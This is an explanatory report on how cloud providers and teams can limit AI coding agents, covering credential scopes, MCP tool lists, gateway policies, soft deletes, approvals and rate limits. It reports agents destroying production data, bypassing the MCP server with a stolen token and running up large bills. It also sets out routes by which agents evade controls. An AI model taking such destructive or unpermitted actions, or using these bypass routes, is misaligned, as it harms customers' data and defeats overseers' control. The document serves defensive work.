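Narrow credentials often fail in ways that are hard to diagnose. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a customer called brezzy1337 reported that a token could create Railway services but not delete them, and that the only explanation was the message "Not Authorized". A Railway employee concluded that it was an OAuth token without an admin scope, and suggested either adding that scope or using a personal API token, which bypasses the scope check. Either change would have given the customer a broader credential. This customer did want to delete services, but a developer in a hurry could easily respond to any refusal by broadening the credential.

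Railway's error codes make such problems harder to solve. The API can return `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR` both when something breaks and when it denies permission. Neither that code nor the message "Not Authorized" identifies the missing permission, whereas an account token with an admin's access usually works.

Tools can also require more access than the task does. In veveeavatar's forum thread, *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, an agent couldn't use the token it had been given. Railway's support bot explained that commands such as `railway whoami` and `railway list` need an account or workspace token. A developer who sensibly gives an agent a project token may see it fail at the first command.

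The choice is also easy to misread when creating a token. On Railway's token page, selecting "No workspace" creates a token for every workspace the user can access. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer, jjao, had to leave the workspace field blank to get this broader token and called that slightly unintuitive. Someone who skips the field because it seems optional gets the most powerful token Railway offers. When Railway (2026) announced its OAuth sign-in in January, it described users copying tokens into other services and hoping they had set the permissions correctly.

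Other companies have tried to make the choice clearer. Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing site, lets users start from a preset such as "Read-Only" and see a summary of what the token can do (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Supabase, a database hosting company, began testing narrower tokens in August. Before creating one, the user sees a review page that shows its access and overall risk level (Supabase, 2026).

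Sometimes the provider doesn't offer a narrower permission. Another customer in mariocodesforfun's thread wanted read-only Railway tokens for AI agents. Adding such permissions takes work, because the provider has to separate operations that it previously treated as one. Cloudflare (2026) did this when it created a permission that allows ending users' sessions but not changing other organization settings. Each new permission also lengthens the list, which can make the creation page harder to understand unless the provider adds presets or summaries.

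Even when a provider adds narrower tokens, agents may not be able to use them. At launch, Supabase's new tokens didn't work with its MCP server, so customers who wanted to connect an agent to that server with a token still had to create an account-wide one. Supabase also left existing tokens valid until they expire or their owners delete them. This avoids breaking customers' scripts, but it leaves old account-wide tokens in files where an agent might find them.

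## Which tools should an agent get, and where are the rules enforced?

Railway's customers can't create a token that only allows adding web domains. An MCP server can still give an agent a tool that adds domains and no tool that deletes volumes, so choosing which tools to provide is another way to limit an agent. How well this works depends on what each tool can do and whether the agent can reach the API another way.

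### One general tool or many narrow ones

AWS chose a general tool, `call_aws`, which can run most AWS API operations. It is the most powerful of the nine tools listed in AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools*, five of which only look up documentation, guidance and regional availability. A separate tool, `run_script`, uses the caller's permissions to run Python code that the model has written.

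Railway's remote MCP server opened in April 2026 with seven narrow tools, such as `list-projects` and `redeploy`. In *Better Rails for Agents*, De Arkland attributes this to the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The agent program includes every tool's definition in the context on every turn, and De Arkland says models choose less well from longer lists, though he gives no figures. Each call's result also takes up context, and diagnosing a failed deployment might take six narrow calls.

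AWS's design also uses less context, because a few tool definitions cover almost the whole API. AWS says `call_aws` supports new APIs within days of their launch. Railway has to build a tool for each new operation. By December 2026, it listed 61 tools, 23 of them for databases.

| | General tool | Narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost every operation | Only operations for which the provider has built a tool |
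| Context | Few definitions, but the model has to know or look up the command | One definition per tool, on every turn |
| Review | The reviewer has to work through the IAM policies | The reviewer can read the list, but has to reread it when it grows |
| What the name reveals | Nothing about the effect | Usually the action, but not the target |

A tool's name matters when an agent program asks the developer for approval. If she tells the program to stop asking about `list-projects`, she has allowed very little, but doing the same for `call_aws` approves both reading a log and deleting a database. For her to tell those apart, the program would have to show her the whole command each time, and she would have to understand it.

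When an agent has a general tool, nearly all the limits on what it can do come from the provider's permissions. AWS's policies are precise enough to set those limits. Railway's tokens are too coarse, so its tool list has to restrict more of what the agent can do.

The credential behind a general tool needs particular care. AWS supplies a proxy that runs on the developer's machine and connects an agent to the MCP server. If the developer sets up the proxy with several credential profiles, it adds an optional `aws_profile` argument to `call_aws`. The model can then choose a profile for each call, including a production profile if one is included in the setup.

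### Can a fixed list stop an agent from going rogue?

Abdelwahab claims that Railway's MCP server can keep an agent from doing damage because it offers only predefined tools. But those tools currently include `delete-service-backup`, `drop-database-index` and `reset-database-password`. An agent that misunderstands its task could do damage with any of these.

The list of narrow tools also includes `railway-agent`, a general tool that passes plain-language requests to Railway's own agent. De Arkland plans to move more and more work into it. Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review, but another tool on the list, `accept-deploy`, commits staged changes. An outside agent could in principle have Railway's agent stage a deletion, then commit it through `accept-deploy`. Railway marks `accept-deploy` as destructive so that agent programs will ask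 the user first, but this works only with programs that respect the mark.

A fixed list also doesn't stop calls that bypass the MCP server, as the PocketOS agent's did. Railway's default setup still gives agents another way to bypass it, because the MCP connection reuses the developer's login to Railway's command-line program, and an agent with a shell can run that program directly. Railway recommends the program for work that depends on the local machine. A version of the MCP server that runs on the developer's machine has a different set of tools, including `remove_volume`.

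A team also cannot use the server with project tokens, Railway's narrowest credential, because the server requires a user's identity for billing and audit records. OAuth is the closest alternative.

Abdelwahab's claim is more accurate for a hosted assistant with no shell and no other credentials. Such an assistant can't delete a volume if none of its tools can do so, either directly or through another agent.

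### Five places to put a rule

A team can enforce rules at several points between the model and the cloud. Checks closer to the model can use more information about the task, but they are easier to bypass than checks closer to the resources.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What an agent with another route avoids |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The whole conversation | The model can ignore the rule on any route |
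| Agent software | The conversation and each tool call, including shell commands | Checks on the calls that a script makes once it is running |
| MCP server | The caller, the tool and its arguments | All of the server's checks, if it uses a shell or another server |
| Gateway | The same, for every server behind it | All of the gateway's checks, if it connects directly |
| The API itself | The principal, operation, resource and condition keys | Nothing, unless the other route uses a different credential |

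The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an agent program gives the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". Lemkin's freeze at Replit was such an instruction. AWS publishes a rules file with instructions for coding agents to make API calls through its MCP server, where AWS marks the calls. The file is useful with a cooperative agent, but it can't force an agent to use the server.

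Agent software can check a call before sending it. In *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tries out such a check built into Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. The software can also block shell commands, but to judge a command like `python repair.py`, it would have to work out what the script does. An agent that can edit files on the laptop may also be able to edit the rules.

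An MCP server can refuse a call or not offer the tool at all. Railway's server uses the same permission checks as the dashboard and the raw API, and De Arkland's sample tool contains no checks of its own. Sharing the checks avoids two sets of rules that disagree. It also means that the server limits which operations the agent can call without reducing the user's rights over the projects she shares.

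A gateway stands between agents and several MCP servers, so a security team can manage the rules for all of them in one place. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider it most important to deny tool calls by default and allow only approved ones. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents* describes a Google gateway that applies company-wide policies even when an agent has built a flawed workflow.

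AWS calls its gateway a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but also says the gateway enforces policies only on traffic routed through it. To prevent the agent from bypassing the gateway, the shop would have to keep cloud credentials behind it and block the agent's other connections to the API.

Only the API receives every request, whatever the route, but it has the least information about the task. This makes it the best place to enforce absolute limits, such as a ban on deleting production files. A rule that depends on a tool's arguments is better enforced at the gateway.

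### A rule that examines the arguments

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy adds such rules to AWS's gateway, and customers can write them in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. AWS announced the feature in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Suppose the shop has a tool called `restart_service`, which takes a service name and an environment. The team registers it on the gateway under the name `ShopOps` and writes this rule:

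```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopOps___restart_service",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  context.input.environment == "staging"
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets name the caller, the tool and the gateway. A bare `principal` matches any caller the gateway has authenticated. The `when` clause checks an argument the model supplied. The policy needs no deny rule because the gateway refuses every call that no rule permits.

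| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| `restart_service`, checkout, `staging` | allowed |
| `restart_service`, checkout, `production` | denied, because the condition is false |
| `delete_service`, checkout, `staging` | denied, because no rule permits this tool |
| `read_log`, checkout, `staging` | denied, until the team adds a rule for it |

The team can also write a `forbid` rule, which overrides any `permit`, as an explicit deny does in IAM. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that when an agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always deny. The model would see `restart_service`, which is sometimes allowed, but not `delete_service`. This saves context and prevents some failed calls. A model might still guess the name of a hidden tool, but the gateway would reject the call.

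The weak point is the environment argument, because the model writes it, whereas the caller's identity can come from a signed token that the model can't alter. If the tool finds its target by service ID and uses the environment only as a log label, the agent could send `staging` with the ID of a production service, and the gateway would allow the call.

The PocketOS request contained a volume ID but no environment. According to AWS, a rule can read the tool's input parameters but can't define new kinds of resource, so the team can't write a rule that looks up which environment a volume belongs to. Either the tool's code has to check that the ID and the environment match, or the tool has to use a credential that works only in staging.

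Rules that check a tool's arguments work poorly with general tools. A gateway rule for `call_aws` would have to interpret a command, because the operation is part of the argument, and a rule for `run_script` would have to interpret a whole program. IAM is a better place to limit both tools, because AWS's services receive each resulting operation separately.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on earlier tool calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). With it, the shop could refuse deletions for the rest of a session once the agent has read customers' delivery notes. This would help against prompt injection, but it would also have stopped the staging agent from deleting the corrupted file after reading the log.

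AWS's *Policy authoring guide* adds that a Dogwood rule can test a score that estimates how likely a text is to be a prompt attack. The gateway applies the rule consistently, but an attack with a low score still gets through.

### Google Cloud's controls on tool calls

Google builds tool-level rules into its IAM system. To use a tool on one of Google's MCP servers, a principal needs both `mcp.tools.call` and the ordinary permission for the underlying operation (Google Cloud, *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*). A principal that has permission to read a dataset but lacks `mcp.tools.call` can't read it through MCP.

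Administrators can attach conditions to `mcp.tools.call`:

| Condition | Tests | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| `resource.service` | Which Google service the tool belongs to | allow and deny policies |
| `tool.name` | The tool's name | allow and deny policies |
| `tool.isReadOnly` | Whether the tool has a read-only label | deny policies only |
| `request.auth.oauth.client_id` | Which agent program is calling | deny policies only |

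An allow policy can therefore give one user a single tool, such as `list_instances`, which lists servers. To block every tool that can change something, Google suggests a deny policy with this condition:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The `false` in the brackets is the value Google uses if the label is missing, so the policy treats a tool without a label as one that can write and blocks it. AWS's condition keys are more dangerous because a missing key can let a call through.

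Google's conditions apply only to `mcp.tools.call`. An administrator can't use them in a deny policy for another permission, such as deleting a stored file, so they have no effect on an agent that uses Google's command-line program. They also don't work on other companies' MCP servers or on Google's server for Resource Manager, the service that organises a customer's projects. AWS's keys go with the request to the service that carries it out, so an AWS customer can allow and deny different operations through the same tool. Google's version is simpler for keeping some users or agent programs away from MCP entirely.

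### Why a "read-only" label is only a claim

MCP lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. De Arkland published the code for Railway's `redeploy` tool, in which the label is one line:

```
annotations: { destructiveHint: true },
```

A programmer typed that line above the code that restarts the service, but nothing in the sample connects the two, so the tool would work the same way if the line said `false`. A label can be wrong because its author lied, made a mistake or later changed the tool without updating the label.

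Anthropic warns users of its connector directory that it can't verify that developers' tools will work as intended or stay the same. The directory lists 16 tools for Railway, five of which don't appear in Railway's own documentation.

Google's read-only condition is on firmer ground because Google writes both the tools and their labels. A customer still has to trust Google's labelling, and the documentation doesn't explain how Google checks it. Before a provider lets a policy depend on a label, it should verify several things:

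1. Which operations the tool can perform with any arguments it accepts. A query tool may be able to delete a table if it accepts any database command and its login allows deletion.
2. What the tool returns. Railway suggests asking an agent to copy a project's environment variables into a file. This only reads from Railway, but such variables often include database passwords, which an agent with a shell could use to change data.
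3. Whether the label is still correct after each release. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* warns that added tools or functions can change an agent's behaviour significantly.

A provider can also run every tool labeled read-only with a credential that cannot write. If a tool is mislabeled and tries to write, the API rejects the request.

### The deny rules that stopped working

AWS once had permissions for its MCP server that resembled Google's. `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` covered use of the server, while `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` covered its read-only and read-write tools. A company could limit its agents to read-only tools by denying the last permission. AWS has withdrawn all three, and according to its troubleshooting guide, deny statements that use them no longer have any effect.

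AWS says customers wanted to apply their existing permissions to agents, without a second set for AI. Its command-line program already works this way. The old division between read-only and read-write tools also didn't suit `call_aws`, which can read a file or delete one. If AWS counted it as a read-write tool, a company that denied those tools would also have been unable to use it for reading.

Now that `InvokeMcp` has been withdrawn, old policy statements that deny it no longer block agents, which can use whatever permissions their credentials carry. Nobody gets an error, and the policy looks the same as it did when it worked. Old statements that allow `InvokeMcp` also have no effect, but they are harmless because the developer's other permissions decide what her agent can do.

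The replacement in AWS's guide is the blanket deny based on `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which blocks reading too. To get a read-only limit back, a team has to list the operations it still wants to permit:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket", "logs:GetLogEvents"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

`NotAction` means every action except the ones listed, so this blocks all other operations that arrive through AWS's MCP servers.

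In a migration like this, a team should add the new deny before the old one stops working, then send a request that should fail and confirm that it does. AWS could have made the change safer by no longer requiring the old permissions while still enforcing statements that denied them. Companies that had blocked their agents would then have kept the block until they removed it.

### How AWS Greenlight writes and checks rules

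Writing a rule for every tool is slow work. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on 1 December 2026, drafts the rules with a language model and checks them with automated reasoning, a way of proving statements by mathematical logic. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the process, which comes down to this:

1. Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations, and the team decides which connections to allow.
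2. The team selects documents and records, such as operating procedures and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from them.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a rule would block, and approves or rejects it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, which enforces them.

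A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program inside it can reach. For a coding agent with a shell, this may be the more useful of the two places to enforce rules, because it can also limit the agent's other routes to the API. Railway's MCP server and its raw API have different host names. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the MCP server would have blocked the PocketOS agent's request to the raw API, even with the stolen token.

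The reasoning in the third step can find problems that are hard to spot by reading. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) mentions combinations of access that could let an agent do something unintended. For example, the shop might allow one tool to read the billing log and another to post in a public chat. Each tool is harmless alone, but an agent with both can publish the log.

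ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used error rates to argue for the service. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 per cent of its steps has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is nearly 37 per cent.) Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule. For example, restarting the wrong service in staging is an error, but the Cedar rule above allows it.

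### What the proof covers

A proof about a rule begins only after a person or a language model has interpreted what the company wants, so Garman's further claim that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" is too strong.

AWS's earlier tools for Cedar turn each policy into a formula and check whether any possible request would satisfy it. If a rule requires the environment to be both `staging` and `production`, the tools can prove that it never permits anything. They can also compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, they find that a new version permits more requests than the old one, including an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old version denied, even though the added condition looks like a tighter limit on discounts.

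Suppose the shop's team tells Greenlight that agents may restart anything except production. The model drafts a rule with this condition:

```
context.input.environment != "production"
```

The analysis can prove that the rule never permits a restart in the `production` environment, and the gateway will enforce the rule on every call. But the shop also has a live system for its European customers, called `live-eu`, and the rule permits a restart there. Although the proof is correct, the agent can still interrupt the European shop, which the team meant to prevent.

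No analysis of the formula could find this mistake, because the formula doesn't include the fact that `live-eu` serves customers. Somebody who knows the shop has to notice it. Greenlight's preview of affected calls helps if `live-eu` appears in it. A better test is to list every environment, have the team mark the ones where it expects the rule to allow restarts, and compare those marks with the rule's results. Writing the condition as `== "staging"` would also have avoided the problem, because the rule would then not allow restarts in any environment the team forgot.

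In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges the limitation for a related service that uses logic to check a model's answers. It says the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that companies will have to test each Greenlight rule only once. One test may be enough to show that the gateway enforces the rule, but the rule's meaning can become outdated whenever the shop adds an environment or changes what a tool does.

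Greenlight also infers rules from agents' past actions, to capture unwritten practices. If the shop's agent has been restarting `live-eu` every week without causing trouble, its log could make this look like accepted practice. The person approving the draft would have to know that nobody had decided to allow it.

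## How can a destructive call be stopped, delayed or undone?

If a badly written rule lets an agent restart `live-eu`, the European shop is interrupted for a few minutes. A similar gap in a rule about deletion could let an agent erase the shop's order history. Rules won't block every damaging call, so a provider also needs ways to limit the harm from calls it accepts. It can hold a change until someone reviews it, delay its effect, or keep a copy of whatever the call destroys.

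### What undo can protect

| Kind of operation | Example from the shop | Can the provider reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open the checkout error log | There is nothing to reverse |
| Reversible change | Lower the checkout service's memory limit | Yes, if it kept the old value |
| Deletion with recovery | Delete a volume that the provider keeps for 48 hours | Yes, until the 48 hours end |
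| Effect that nobody can recall | Publish customers' addresses or leak a key | No |

A cloud provider can undo changes only within its own systems. It can restore a setting or a volume because it controls the resource and still has the old version, but it can't delete a customer list from a stranger's computer. Revoking a leaked key doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it.

Reading data doesn't change it, but may be the first step in leaking it. In his Help Net Security interview, Thakker points out that an ordinary request to an approved website can carry data out in the web address. He wants agents that have read text from outsiders to get someone's approval before sending data out or doing anything else consequential. Leaks have to be prevented because a recovery period can't undo them.

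An agent can't tell from the word "delete" whether an operation can be undone. Akamai's cloud customers can't undo the deletion of a volume (Akamai's *Delete a volume*). Roboflow, which hosts computer vision projects, moves deleted projects to a trash folder for 30 days, even when the request comes through its API (Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*). Deleting a project also cancels any running training job, and restoring the project presumably doesn't recover the lost hours of training.

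### Railway's 48-hour window

A soft delete lets the customer reverse a deletion for a fixed period before the provider destroys the data. Railway extended its 48-hour soft delete from the dashboard to the API within days of the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

Another customer had already lost data through this gap. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so this was probably a person's mistake, but the new delay would have helped just as much.

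Railway now freezes a deleted volume and emails the workspace's admins a link that cancels the deletion when opened. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer tried to rescue a database by attaching its frozen volume to a service. The command reported success, but the customer couldn't open the files and lost the data, which came from a development system. An agent that noticed its own mistake could easily try the same thing.

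The 48 hours run through the weekend:

1. On Friday at 18:00, the shop's agent deletes the production volume. Railway emails the link to the admins, who have just gone home.
2. On Sunday at 18:00, the deletion becomes final.
3. On Monday at 09:00, the team returns to work, 15 hours too late.

A 72-hour window would last until 18:00 on Monday and give the team nine hours to act, unless Monday is a public holiday. The team would probably hear complaints about a deleted live shop on Friday evening, but might not miss a database for monthly reports for weeks. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked Railway to recover a client's live project, with about 88 products and its order history, after the 48-hour window had closed. An employee replied that Railway keeps no snapshots beyond that.

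AWS's Recycle Bin keeps deleted disk volumes, snapshots and server images for a period the customer chooses, according to AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin*. A sensible minimum is the longest time that warning emails might go unread.

The agent also must not be able to end the recovery window early. Roboflow's users can empty the trash immediately, and an agent told to tidy up might do so. Permission to destroy deleted items early should therefore be separate from permission to delete. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, Railway's support bot told alfer-svg (2026) that nobody can shorten the 48-hour window, which is inconvenient for the customer but means an agent can't shorten it either.

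alfer-svg had tried to delete the same volume in several different ways. Each attempt reported success, but the volume stayed on the list. One of the early attempts had worked, and the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. An agent that checks its own work could misread the list in the same way and try something more drastic. The API's reply to `volumeDelete` was just `true`. A reply such as "recoverable until 18 August, 16:35 UTC" would have explained what was happening.

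### Losses that don't count as deletions

A soft delete covers only the operations that the provider treats as deletions. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked about a replaced volume and was told that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped one does not.

*Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, July 2026) describes a data loss that involved no deletion request. denseflux, a Railway customer, had asked an agent, apparently Railway's own, to set up LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. The agent created a new database for LiteLLM but entered the production database's address in LiteLLM's settings, and LiteLLM overwrote the production data. denseflux had no backup, and Railway's support bot refused to restore the data because Railway's policy excludes users' own actions, including those an agent takes for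 them. The only account of the cause is denseflux's, but the bot didn't dispute it.

An agent can also connect to a database and empty a table. Railway's API can't delay this because it receives no request. Point-in-time recovery can undo the damage. The database continuously copies its log of changes to separate storage, and the customer can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in the recorded history. According to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, that history goes back about four weeks, and the rebuilt database appears beside the original without replacing it. But the customer has to turn the feature on before the accident, and Railway's MCP server has a tool that agents can use to turn it off.

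### Proposing a change without applying it

Staging a change means recording it and showing it to someone before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard collects edits in a changeset that lists old and new values side by side (Railway's *Staged Changes*). The user can discard individual edits before deploying the rest. Staging protects only against changes made through interfaces that use it, and the raw API that PocketOS's agent called had no staging step.

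AWS has a similar feature in CloudFormation, a service that builds and changes a group of resources, called a stack, from a written description. A change set lists what an update would do to the stack. AWS gives each step its own permission, so the shop can let its agent prepare a change set but not run it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
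        "cloudformation:CreateChangeSet",
        "cloudformation:DescribeChangeSet"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudformation:*:111122223333:stack/shop-*/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "cloudformation:ExecuteChangeSet",
        "cloudformation:UpdateStack",
        "cloudformation:DeleteStack"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The deny includes `UpdateStack` and `DeleteStack` because they change a stack without a change set. The agent's role must also lack direct permissions over the resources, or the agent could bypass CloudFormation and delete the database with an ordinary database request. Thakker recommends the same division for any agent that works on infrastructure, letting it write the change and run the preview but putting the change through the same review as an engineer's.

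A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Before Grigorev's agent ran `terraform destroy`, a dry run would have listed the course database among the resources to remove. The agent's one-line proposal did not list it. A dry run's accuracy depends on the record the tool compares against. If an engineer has changed a server by hand since the last deployment, a comparison between the old and new descriptions won't include that change. AWS therefore offers a three-way comparison between the last deployment, the requested state and the resources' actual state.

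Some changes are hard to judge from a list. A migration, which changes the structure of a database, may look fine there and still damage the database's rows. In a post on Railway's blog, Saraceno has an agent copy the staging database into a temporary environment and run the migration there. Changes to the copy don't affect staging, and the reviewer can open the result before accepting it. But the copy may contain real customers' data, which the agent can still leak.

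A preview only works as an approval step if the agent can't confirm the call itself. Railway's local MCP server, which runs on the customer's machine, returns a preview of a destructive call and then waits for a second call with `confirm: true` (Railway). The preview might help the model catch a mistake, such as choosing the wrong volume, but the model can send the confirmation without a person's approval.

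### Deletion locks

The deletion protection that Grigorev turned on after his loss blocks a single mistaken deletion call, but an agent with enough permissions can turn it off and try again.

A lock is much stronger when the agent lacks permission to remove it. On AWS, the permission needed to turn off a database's deletion protection, `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, also covers routine changes such as resizing, so a team that withholds it blocks those changes too. Providers could fix this by making lock removal a separate operation with its own permission.

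Customers also need to check what a lock prevents. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes an operation that locks a backup to keep it from expiring. It also lists an operation for deleting backups, and it's not clear whether a lock would prevent deletion.

### Backups that the agent's credential can't reach

A backup offers little protection if the same credential can delete both the data and the backup. Railway's volume backups are convenient for undoing a bad deployment, but wiping the volume deletes all of them, and customers can restore them only into the same project and environment (Railway's *Backups*). According to Railway's Postgres guide, only copies stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project.

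The guide provides a script that makes such a copy every night at 03:00. It recommends storing the copies in a separate bucket, or one outside Railway, but its instructions put the bucket in the same project, so deleting the project could destroy both the database and the copies. The script also gets the bucket's password from the service's settings, which an agent working on the project may be able to read. It is safer to store the copies in another account, using a credential that can add new copies but can't delete or replace old ones.

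A backup's age matters as well as its location. If the shop copies its database at 03:00 and the agent destroys the original at 18:00, the team loses 15 hours of orders. Railway advises customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was.

AWS sells a stricter version called a logically air-gapped vault, which keeps backups isolated from the customer's other systems. Nobody can alter the backups in it. AWS says that even an intruder with root access to the customer's accounts can't damage them. The customer may be locked out of those accounts, however, and so needs another way to reach the backups.

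That other way uses a second AWS organization set up only for recovery. Someone uses an account there to request access to the vault, and a team of approvers votes on the request. If enough approve, AWS creates an access point through which the account can restore the backups but can't change or delete them (AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*). An agent working in the shop's main account would have no credentials for any of these steps.

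### An approval that covers one request

Vuppala's design for single-use requests, in Biometric Update, also sets out what a person's approval should contain. If the shop's provider applied it to deletion, the developer might see this:

```
repair-agent, acting for dev@shop.example, asks to:

Delete volume    shop-orders-db
Environment      production
Size             41 GB, last written 2 minutes ago
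Recoverable      until Sunday 18:00

Valid for one use in the next 10 minutes.
```

The provider has to write this text from its own records, because an agent that has confused two volumes would describe the deletion as removing an unused cache, and the developer would have no reason to refuse. The line about the last write is probably the most useful, because an unused volume doesn't receive new data every few minutes.

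Once a person approves a request, the provider should carry out the stored version it showed them, not a new request from the agent. In Vuppala's example, where an employee wants access to a dashboard, the service that grants access reads the details from the approval record and ignores anything the agent sends at that stage, so access to a different dashboard needs a new approval. The service also checks again that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

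The approval must also include proof the agent can't produce itself. For risky requests, Vuppala suggests a passkey (a key on a phone or security device that works only after its owner unlocks it) or a biometric check that can detect a live person. Such an approval is narrower than the recent-sign-in condition on `ProductionDeleteRole`, which allows every deletion in the session.

AWS's multi-party approval has several of these features. AWS emails the approvers when a request arrives, and they vote in a separate portal. The request expires if too few respond in time. An administrator can't replace the approvers without the team's approval. Since May 2026, approvers have also had to enter a six-digit code from an email when they vote (AWS, 2026). An agent with access to an approver's mailbox could read the code, so a passkey would be better proof of identity. The agent would still have to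 get into the portal and persuade the other approvers.

However, the shop can't use multi-party approval to protect a production database. A January draft of AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) listed only four protected operations, all about access to isolated backup vaults. AWS also advises against using it for operations that can't wait, and small customers may not have the two AWS services it requires.

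### How many approvals a person can read

Most organisations have people check each step an agent takes, according to ITWeb. At ten seconds a step, checking 1,000 steps takes nearly three hours. At the 0.1 per cent error rate Garman used in his keynote, one of those steps would be wrong on average. The reviewer might have approved several hundred correct steps before reaching it, and by then is unlikely to be reading closely.

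The usual approach is to ask for human approval only when the possible damage is large. The staging agent could read logs and restart staging services without approval, and the provider would ask the developer only before the agent permanently destroys production data or lets customers' data leave the company. With a long recovery window, even fewer actions need approval, since a deletion that the team can reverse for two weeks may need only a notice.

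Railway tells users to review destructive actions with special care, but its list of these actions includes `redeploy` alongside `remove_volume`. Redeploying is routine on many projects, and a developer who approves ten redeployments a day may well approve the removal of a volume just as readily.

Asking for confirmation only before dangerous operations can fail because someone has to decide in advance which operations are dangerous. denseflux's agent only filled in a database address for a new service. To see a reason to ask, the provider would have had to notice that the address belonged to a production database another application was already using.

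### Limits on speed and quantity

A rate limit caps the damage an agent can do before someone stops it. If an agent deletes ten files a second and the team needs five minutes to detect it and cut off its access, the agent deletes 3,000 files. With a limit of one deletion every ten minutes, it deletes at most one file.

That result depends on how the provider counts deletions. If the count resets at fixed times, such as 09:00 and 09:10, an agent can delete one file just before 09:10 and another just after. The provider should therefore measure ten minutes from the last deletion. It should also count across the whole account, because otherwise ten sub-agents with separate credentials would get ten deletions. And it has to count resources instead of requests, since a single request to AWS's storage service can delete up to 1,000 files.

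A rate limit would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent did the damage with a single deletion. For large resources, a limit on how much data can be deleted is more useful. A provider could require approval to delete any volume above a certain size, or more than a small share of a project's data in one day.

The same rate limit on deletions can't suit every environment. At one deletion every ten minutes, clearing 200 old test databases would take more than 33 hours. The shop could set a strict limit in production and a loose one in staging, provided the agent can't move resources between the two environments.

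Creating resources needs limits too, because the bill is hard to reverse. The agents in Thakker's example spent about $500,000 in 36 hours. At that average rate, they would have reached a daily limit of $1,000 in under five minutes. Such a limit is hard to enforce because a server costs almost nothing when an agent starts it but keeps adding to the bill until someone stops it. Thakker suggests a spending cap that ends the agent's session, but the servers it started would keep running, and shutting them down automatically might take a live service offline. The provider could instead add up the hourly price of everything the agent has running and refuse any new server that would push the total above a fixed limit.

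AWS announced Amazon Bedrock Gateway in December 2026. It gives each user, group or application a dollar budget for language models and checks the budget before a request reaches the model, as Garman explained in a keynote quoted in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reports that the spending limits are still in a closed preview. These limits stop an agent from running up a large bill by calling a model thousands of times. But a model call that leads an agent to start 100 servers may cost only a few cents, and the budget doesn't cover the servers.

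### What delay costs

A 48-hour window most often disrupts automated clean-up. If the shop's tests create and delete 50 databases a day, about 100 deleted databases will be awaiting permanent removal at any moment. Someone has to pay to store them, and they may count towards the customer's storage limit. Scripts that wait for a resource to disappear could also stall for two days.

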